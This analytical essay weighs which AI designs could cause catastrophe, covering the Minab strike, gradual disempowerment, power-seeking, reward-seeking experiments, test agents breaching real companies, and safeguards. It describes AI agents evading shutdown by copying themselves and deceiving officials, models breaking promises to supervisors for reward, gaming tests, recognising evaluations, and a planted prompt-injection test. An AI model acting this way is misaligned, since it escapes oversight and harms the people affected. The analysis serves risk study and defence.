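On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average.

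A Bloomberg investigation gives the most detailed account of the causes, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary of the investigation, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline overstates this finding by blaming only AI. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also attributes the error to both old intelligence and faults in high-speed, AI-assisted targeting. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

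If the press accounts are right, the strike was a cascade in which an outdated record led to a recommendation, which led to an attack. But analysts working without AI might have trusted the same record. Maven may mainly have sped up the process, which leaves people less time to notice that a building has become a school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, someone who approves a target may have little to go on except the system's recommendation.

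Nobody has established that AI caused the deaths in the strike. The military began an investigation in March, but Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released the results. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a legal judgement and not a finding about software. It is also unclear what kind of AI was involved. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude at the time, but the company's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

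### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions are starting to hand many decisions to AI, including military targeting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Their argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but it would have less reason to do so if its taxes came from AI companies instead.

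Competition then pushes institutions to replace people. A firm that has staff check every decision will lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Voters could demand laws against this, but firms that profit from AI can spend some of that money influencing politicians and public opinion. Making each AI system follow its owner's instructions wouldn't help much, because the owners face the same competitive pressure.

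Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while losing influence. If the economy grows tenfold and people's share of income falls from 60% to 10%, their income rises by two-thirds, but they direct only a tenth of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't meet their basic needs.

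*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent ending. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh calls it decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake news and surveillance have destroyed public trust. A cyberattack that a society in better condition might have survived then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets fail, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

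The two accounts differ in how capable AI must be. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path starts with many kinds of AI system, each disrupting only part of society, so it does not require AGI. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can compete with people at nearly all mental work. They contrast this with earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people able to move into other jobs.

### Objections to the gradual accounts

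Fully replacing people may require very general AI. If machines did 90% of the work but an essential 10% still needed people, employers and governments would still depend on those people, who could refuse to cooperate. However, the remaining workers might be a small group whose interests differ from everyone else's. A large enough collection of specialised services could also cover the same work as a single AGI, as Drexler proposed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence of the systems behind gradual loss of control as "variable". That seems right for a partial loss of influence, but a complete loss would need general ability, either in one system or in many together.

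Institutions may also adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People organise, strike, change laws and reject technologies, and any of these could slow the process or reverse it. The criticism is slightly too sweeping, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way and Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail. But neither account shows that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that a forecast without serious political conflict is hard to believe. (He doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be the greatest disruption.)

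Recent attempts to adapt have had mixed results. Regulators introduced new rules after the 2010 flash crash, but these did not adequately protect investors in another flash crash in August 2015. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that after the Minab school strike, the American command for the region tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This may well prevent similar mistakes, but it also gives AI a larger part in the decision, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of shift.

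The time scale is unknown too, as Kasirzadeh says, and her diagram of accumulating risk has no units on its time axis. Elections and new laws would have far more chances to correct a process that takes 50 years than one that takes five. Without a time scale, it is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory, because a decade without a collapse would be compatible with it.

### Disaster and permanent loss

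Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, noting how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered.

The flash crash shows that simple programs with different owners can cause enormous losses within minutes. A similar cascade of failures in a power grid or a military command could plausibly kill many people, so a disaster doesn't require AGI. But none of this evidence shows damage from which civilisation could not recover. The case for that possibility rests on the arguments about disempowerment and accumulating fragility, and its strongest version assumes AI that can do nearly everything people do.

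The market's recovery in 2010 depended on a trading pause that the programs couldn't override and on buyers who were free to return once prices looked wrong. A society that gave those roles to the same kind of systems would have more trouble recovering, even from an ordinary failure.

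## Which dangers need a general, goal-directed system

The trading programs of 2010 did nothing to stop the exchange from pausing the market. A system that understood the pause, and had a goal that the pause threatened, might have tried to prevent it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between nuclear contamination, which is dangerous and hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it, and a power-seeking AI, which would work against the people trying to stop it. The strongest case that some dangers require generality is based on the abilities such an AI would need to succeed.

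### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategic planning or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
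- Strategic awareness means that its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A general, goal-directed system might seek power that nobody gave it, because power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it helps with almost any long-term objective. It doesn't follow that every capable system will seek power, since a system may have only short-term objectives, or objectives that rule out harming people.

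Advanced capability does not require AGI. Carlsmith avoids the term and includes systems that are worse than people in some fields. A model that was superhuman only at breaking into computer networks could qualify, and so could several models working together on one task.

A structure predictor that chemists run by hand does no agentic planning. A coding agent does some, because it revises its plan when a step fails. Whether a composed system does any depends on its orchestrator. A fixed program only follows the plan its author wrote, while a language model can make a new one. A system can also plan without being general. A chess engine plans far ahead, but its model of the world contains only the board.

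Strategic awareness is much harder for a narrow system to have. The system has to represent in some form that it runs on computers other people own, that those people can switch it off, and that money can buy more computers. A protein model has no such information. A language model picks up a great deal of it from ordinary text, long before it can do everything people can. The knowledge also has to affect the system's plans, so being able to write an essay on how companies shut down faulty servers is not enough. If one part of a composed system has the knowledge and another makes the plans, the whole system has strategic awareness only when that knowledge affects the plans.

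A general-purpose agent that falls short of AGI could therefore meet all three conditions. A specialised model could meet them only if its field included people and institutions, which would make it fairly general. Loss of control seems to require broad knowledge and planning in the same system, but it does not require AGI.

People can also supply the planning and awareness. The United States developed Stuxnet, a sophisticated and destructive computer program, to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but people provided the strategy, the intelligence and years of preparation. A small group could similarly use much stronger specialised systems to seize power. That would be misuse rather than an AI takeover, though a permanent dictatorship might be no better for everyone else. The group would have to communicate, move money and direct its systems, which would leave evidence for investigators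 and limit how much it could do at once. An autonomous system would need human accomplices less.

### Taking power and keeping it

A system can meet Carlsmith's conditions and still fail, because holding on to power while people resist takes many skills, not just the one needed to break into a computer.

An AI agent that is superb at hacking might need other skills to survive on its own. Suppose it copies itself onto a thousand rented servers and has to find money for the rent. The hosting companies notice unusual activity and close some of its accounts. Investigators trace the payments, and a court orders the remaining companies to disconnect the machines. To overcome these obstacles, the agent might have to run a business, invent a convincing identity, deceive an official, hire a lawyer or persuade someone to look after equipment. Hacking may help with several of these tasks, but it is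 not enough for all of them.

People resisting an AI agent can also choose where to attack it. If the agent is brilliant online but doesn't understand courts, they can use the courts. Its security therefore depends more on its weakest important skill than on its average skill. Improving its already superhuman hacking doesn't help if its opponents can defeat it by cutting off the electricity.

A chain of specialist models could cover several of these fields and still break easily. For example, a fixed program might send work from a hacking model to a payments model and then to a persuasion model. If a bank freezes the account, the payments model can try other accounts. If those fail too, no component can identify the underlying problem, a shortage of computing power, which the system might be able to solve without a bank. An adaptable agent could respond to obstacles that nobody had built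 a component to handle. It could drop the payment plan, trade stolen information for computing time, or find a person willing to help.

Some evidence supports this. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents did much worse than a single agent at Minecraft tasks, in which each step depended on the one before. But those teams consisted of general models, and nobody was trying to defeat them, so the results are only weak evidence of how specialists would do against determined opponents.

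A general orchestrator would overcome much of the weakness by replanning and sending the specialists new instructions. A patchwork AGI could do the same even if no single member had all the necessary knowledge, but either system would still need general ability.

How much skill a system needs also depends on how much people resist. If a society has already handed its economy and government to AI, as in gradual disempowerment, a much less capable system might be able to stop people from taking them back. Some catastrophes don't require anyone to hold power afterwards. An engineered epidemic that killed everyone would be permanent even if the model that helped design it could do nothing else. The argument from resistance is therefore strong for an AI takeover but doesn't cover every route to extinction.

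### Whether broad training affects motives

General systems might also be more dangerous because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. But a model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. They also mention a pneumonia model that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

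Those two models learned shortcuts that were useless outside their own tasks. A more general shortcut would be to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whether or not the user wants it. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

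Training a model on many games might favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that work in only one game. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single game. Training can reinforce a trick specific to that game up to 10,000 times. If the developers instead spread the same 10,000 attempts evenly over 1,000 games, training can reinforce each game's trick at most ten times, while the general habit could still help in every attempt.

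The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* makes the idea more exact. If *p* is the chance that the model reasons about reward during an attempt, its average reward is

R = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *a* is the average reward when it reasons this way and *b* is the average when it doesn't. Training raises *p* if *a* is greater than *b*. On a single task, *b* may soon catch up as the model learns how to do the task properly, and the pressure towards reward-seeking then disappears. If the tasks are varied and skills at one don't carry over to another, *b* rises more slowly, so the pressure lasts longer.

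In this toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for reward-seeking to dominate. The relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so if a tenfold fall in the starting frequency requires three times as many kinds of task, another tenfold fall requires about three times as many again. The result depends on assumptions about how well reward-seeking and ordinary skills transfer, and nobody has measured that transfer in the most advanced models.

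Experiments have tested other parts of this account. Apollo Research tested its framework on several training pipelines and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method that borrows from population genetics. Beam's engineers used how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much advantage it had under the reward, to predict how behaviours would change. They also fitted an equation for reward growth to a single training run, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in 318 runs. This is good evidence that engineers can predict some of what training selects for, but it doesn't test whether variety itself encourages reward-seeking.

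The most direct evidence of reward-seeking comes from an experiment in Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents describing a grader whose preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

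In one test, a model could either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to complete a task. A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so reward-seeking increased with training, at least in this run. However, the experiment did not compare broad training with narrow training.

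In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it is still a reason to doubt that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Wanting a high score is also very different from wanting power. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker cares about its reward in the current episode, meaning the attempt it is making now. Like one of Drexler's services, it would have little use for power after the episode ended. A system with a related motive, such as wanting to be the version that developers keep, could plan further ahead. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems write answers to fit known tests and play down problems to score well.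 It also describes how such motives might lead to human disempowerment, but calls that part of the analysis inherently speculative.

If the prediction about variety is right, specialised training may be safer in this respect. It could still teach a model the wrong goal, but a goal such as running to the right would matter little outside one game. The advantage would be smaller for the many specialised commercial models that begin as general models, because they may keep habits from their earlier training. A coding agent may also practise on thousands of very different programs, so its training can be varied even though it works in one field. Varied training also favours good general habits, such as checking a calculation, so avoiding it would make those habits less likely.

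### When test agents reached real systems

General-purpose agents can break into real systems when people misjudge the agents' surroundings. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had done this to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers look for code to use in their own products.

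Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers reported another case, which is not among these four.

Other developers had similar problems. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express described Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. In these tests, general-purpose models worked as agents with tools that let them act on other computers.

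*Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes two interpretations of the incidents. One camp blames careless network security and testing, while the other sees models that are about to escape their makers' control. The explanations are partly compatible, because the internet connection was a human mistake, but a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that the targets were real.

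Judged by Carlsmith's conditions, the agents had considerable skill at hacking and could plan a series of steps. But they showed little strategic awareness, since they misjudged whether they were in a simulation. The investigation describes them as pursuing assigned tasks rather than trying to gain lasting power. The malfunctions were serious, but they were not loss of control in the sense used here, because people could still stop the agents.

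The incidents are also weak evidence that generality was the problem, because strong skill, autonomy and access to real systems were enough to cause harm. A specialised hacking agent with the same instructions and internet connection might well have attacked the same companies. It might have been even less likely to notice that they were real, because recognising a real business takes knowledge from outside cybersecurity. The general models had some of that knowledge but didn't act on it.

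### Runaway progress

AI could also become dangerous by speeding up AI research until people can no longer keep up. Drexler argued that this doesn't require a single self-improving agent, because separate services could automate the research. This danger therefore needs separate treatment from the danger of a system that seeks power.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks in 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Four years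 of progress at the old rate would take two years at double speed, a little over three years at 1.3 times, and 16 months at three times.

METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index that summarises performance across benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' are.

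METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the old rate and everything else 20%. METR considers this split substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves serious attention because METR had unusual access, but its wide range matters as much as its central figure.

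AI research can speed up without leading to runaway progress, and a single speedup isn't enough to tell which will happen. Suppose researchers take 12 months to double some measure of AI ability. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so in theory the measure would grow without limit within two years. But if the remaining problems get harder as fast as AI speeds up the work, each doubling will still take 12 months.

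Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He cites METR's finding of no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. His argument is a good reason to prepare for fast progress, but the extrapolation assumes that a trend only about a year old will continue.

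METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

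These findings partly support Drexler. The acceleration comes from an organisation in which staff and AI models work together, and METR could measure it without finding a program that rewrites itself. But Drexler imagined many specialised services, while Anthropic builds general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether narrow tools alone could have produced the same speed-up. A system could automate all of AI research without being able to negotiate a lease or diagnose a disease, since AI research is only one field.

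Runaway research could also produce a system that meets all of Carlsmith's conditions. A company might use systems short of AGI to reach AGI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. Even if loss of control requires a general system, the danger may start to grow before such a system exists.

### From disaster to extinction

Severe harm is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three such outcomes, which can overlap: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment counts only if people have no realistic way of regaining their influence.

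An existential catastrophe caused by AI would not necessarily require AGI. It could start with an autonomous system that has the wrong objective, human misuse, organisational failure, or developers competing to deploy unsafe systems. If the pathway involves a disaster, the effects would have to spread widely and people would have to fail to stop them. Even then, the disaster would be existential only if humanity did not survive or could not recover. An argument for any of these pathways needs evidence for each step.

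A specialised AI model that designs a dangerous virus would be evidence for only the beginning of one pathway. It would not show that the virus could reach isolated populations, that every medical response would fail, or that the survivors could not rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

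General, goal-directed AI makes the final steps toward permanent loss easier to imagine. A capable system with the goal of preventing recovery could monitor survivors and respond to each attempt to rebuild. A virus can evolve, but it can't read the plans for a vaccine and sabotage the factory. This is the best reason to connect generality with permanent loss, although extinction would be permanent even if nothing opposed recovery afterward, and gradual disempowerment may not require a hostile system.

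Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem of keeping AI under control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems to cause important effects at time *t*, and C_control is society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap grows if AI capability rises faster than control. But the two quantities have no common unit, and a growing gap isn't necessarily dangerous if existing safeguards still have a large margin. The equation can therefore help organise questions but cannot produce a forecast. It also shows that a system need not surpass people at everything to be hard to control. A limited system could be hard to control if it has access to many important decisions and oversight of those decisions is poor.

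The analysis is conceptual and does not estimate the probability of extinction. It explains well what someone would have to prove, but doesn't show that any complete pathway is likely or which one is most dangerous. It therefore supports the possibility of catastrophe without AGI more with logic than with empirical evidence.

### Which designs can cause which harms

The table compares the four kinds of harm with the four designs. "Shown" means an experiment or real event has produced the harm, or the dangerous ability behind it, on some scale, though not necessarily a catastrophic one. "Plausible" means the main steps have some support but nobody has demonstrated them together, and "unsupported" means an essential step lacks good evidence. No entry for a single AGI is marked "shown", because people do not agree that one exists.

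| Harm | Specialised model that people run | General-purpose model with tools | Composed system | Single AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Shown: a drug-discovery model proposed known chemical-warfare agents | Shown: models helped find weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Shown: experimenters misused combinations of separately safe models | Plausible: it could help with more steps of an attack |
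| Malfunction | Shown: a pneumonia model learned to recognise hospitals | Shown: agents in tests entered real companies' systems | Shown: agents ignored one another and left results unchecked | Plausible: a wrong objective could affect many kinds of work |
| Harm that accumulates across society | Plausible for partial loss of influence; unsupported for permanent disempowerment | Plausible: institutions could hand over many decisions | Plausible: connected services could replace much human work | Plausible: it could replace people in nearly all mental work |
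| Loss of control | Unsupported: it lacks broad planning and strategic awareness | Plausible: it could meet Carlsmith's conditions without being AGI | Plausible with a general orchestrator; unsupported with narrow models and a fixed program | Plausible: it has the breadth to adapt to human resistance |

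## Safeguards for systems made of many models

Most AI safety methods act on one model at a time. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it and decides whether to release it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that researchers developed most of these methods with a single powerful system in mind. The methods remain useful when many models work together, because a reckless agent is dangerous in any group. But a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, so safeguards also have to act on the connections between parts, the assembled system and the people who assemble it.

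### Limiting the parts

One precaution is to limit what each model in the system can do. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes three ways to do this: restricting an AI's autonomy, generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

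Developers restrict an agent's autonomy mainly with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can change or contact. In work on its coding agent Claude Code, cited in the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs two barriers. One stops the agent from altering sensitive system files, and the other stops it from sending private data over the network. If either is missing, a hijacked agent can get around the other.

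Under the related principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions that its current task requires. An agent that books travel needs a payment card when it makes the booking but not while it compares prices. The principle also helps prevent dangerous combinations of permissions. At the imaginary telephone company, software could refuse to let an agent read bills and payment details at the same time. This safeguard fails if the agent saves what it read under the first permission and still has it when it gets the second.

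These limits also depend on people setting them correctly. A configuration mistake allowed Claude models to break into real companies during tests. Huawei Cloud has warned customers not to grant an agent permissions "with a single click to save time".

Developers can restrict a model's generality by filtering hazardous knowledge out of its training data or by suppressing it after training, which is called unlearning. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after training did. The best unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download. Neither filtering nor unlearning prevents a model with a search engine from looking up what its developer removed.

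The third restriction, on intelligence, means giving simple jobs to weaker models, which saves money and reduces what each part of the system can do. But a person can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send them to different models, none of which needs to be very capable.

The Singapore Consensus describes many such methods but concludes that they are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". A method is uncompetitive if customers prefer a rival product without the restriction. Removing information about viruses doesn't make a transcription tool worse, but it might make a tool for vaccine research useless. Restrictions therefore work best on specialised products that don't need the dangerous skill.

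### Governing the connections

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents buy and sell services inside a controlled market, which would have four layers of protection.

| Layer | What it acts on | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Dealings between agents | Software slows or pauses trading when activity surges | Agents learn to stay just below the trigger |
| Baseline agent safety | Each agent, before and after entry | Overseers can stop an agent and every task it has passed on | Agents that pass alone may be dangerous together |
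| Monitoring and oversight | The whole network | Analysts look for clusters of agents that suddenly gain new abilities | Agents act too fast for people to follow, or manipulate them |
| Regulation | Owners and operators | Insurers charge more for riskier agents | A powerful company, or the agents themselves, gains control of the central bodies |

The four layers can compensate for one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons, which is unlikely if they all rely on the same AI model to detect danger.

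The market is designed to be insulated from the outside. Agents reach outside data only through approved gateways, and people check actions such as payments before they take effect. Barriers also separate sections inside the market, so an agent in the section for running code could call one in the section for private data only through a monitored gateway. This addresses dependencies between agents that tests of single agents miss, although someone has to know which sections to keep apart.

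Insulating the market makes it less useful, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but every channel they use to do this can also let harm out. Human checks are also expensive. If 1,000 agents each request one approval an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, the market needs 34 people on duty at all times. An operator under pressure to cut costs will probably shorten the checks.

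Reputation gives owners a financial reason to behave well, and a bond would add another. An agent would deposit the bond before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose cheating earns €1,000 and the overseer catches one cheat in five. The bond must exceed €5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the overseer catches only one in 100, the bond must exceed €100,000, which would exclude many honest small firms. A bond also does little to deter someone who wants to cause harm and doesn't mind losing the money.

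For liability, Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law, which can hold a firm responsible as a single legal entity without working out each employee's share. A group of agents could have a similar status. Each agent would also carry an identity code tied to its legal owner, so that investigators could trace a harmful action to that owner. The analogy works well for a team with one operator but less well for a temporary group whose members belong to 50 owners. A firm has assets and managers before anything goes wrong, while a temporary group may have neither.

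A bigger difficulty is that agents already work on the open internet. The Singapore Consensus cites Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, and Conway, a project whose agents can earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Owners have little reason to move their agents into a market with taxes, bonds and inspections while the agents can earn money outside it. Tomašev and colleagues present their framework as preparation for a future network and suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses.

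Companies are adopting some parts of the proposal without an enclosed market. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offer identity services for agents, and that Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits how many can run at once and how far they can delegate. These controls are useful, but they apply only to agents whose owners choose those services. Tomašev and colleagues hope that a network will be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That is plausible in a market that records every transaction, but much less so on the open internet.

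### Testing the assembled system

A developer can test a model once for all its customers before release, but the result may not apply to the systems they build with it. The software around a model can change both its test scores, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, and its safety. The Singapore Consensus cites studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that models were often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they acted as agents than when they acted as chatbots. A model's record of refusals in conversation can therefore overstate how safe it will be with tools.

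Testers give the assembled system the tools and permissions it will have in use. For example, to test an AI travel agent that can read its user's email and spend up to €500, they would set up dummy accounts with the same limits and hide an instruction in a hotel's web page telling the agent to forward the user's messages. They would then check where the messages and the money went, as well as what the model wrote. Bengio and colleagues recommend recording the system's version, its environment, the task and the standard for success, since a result without these details is hard to apply to any other set-up. They also advise companies to test agents together even if each has passed when tested alone.

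Some evaluations already test how a model behaves with tools. Petri, Anthropic's testing software, uses one AI agent to build simulated situations with realistic tools and run another model through them. AI judges then score the records and pass the most worrying ones to people. Anthropic used Petri in a joint exercise with OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in independent tests. Petri does not test a model with the particular permissions that a given customer will grant.

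Microsoft went further and tested large numbers of interacting agents. According to the Singapore Consensus, it identified risks that arise only in the network, including harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent and attacks that pass through a chain of agents without any of them noticing. This more strongly supports testing whole systems, because no test of a single agent could have found those risks.

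The more closely a test resembles real use, the more damage a mistake in the set-up can do, and Anthropic's four break-ins all began as tests. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research found so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Companies may also be unwilling to let rivals test their agents. Every new tool or permission creates an untested system, so a company needs to repeat at least part of the test after each change.

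### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build from them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a narrow model above the threshold doesn't count as general-purpose, while a sufficiently general one below it can.

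The Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission can change as technology develops. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

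A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Estimates of training compute for a mixture-of-experts model count only the active parameters. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has about 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under the threshold. Later stages of training also count, so the total may be above or below it. A threshold like this is easy to apply, but a model just below it is hardly safer than one just above.

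Under the EU's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. For finished systems, the strictest duties depend mainly on how the system is used. A system that sorts job applications or helps to run critical infrastructure is "high-risk", whether the model inside it is general or narrow. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents have no category of their own, so both sets of rules can apply to them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

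By December 2026, only some of this was enforceable. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and until August 2028 for those inside regulated products. For now, the law therefore applies more to general-purpose models than to the systems people build from them.

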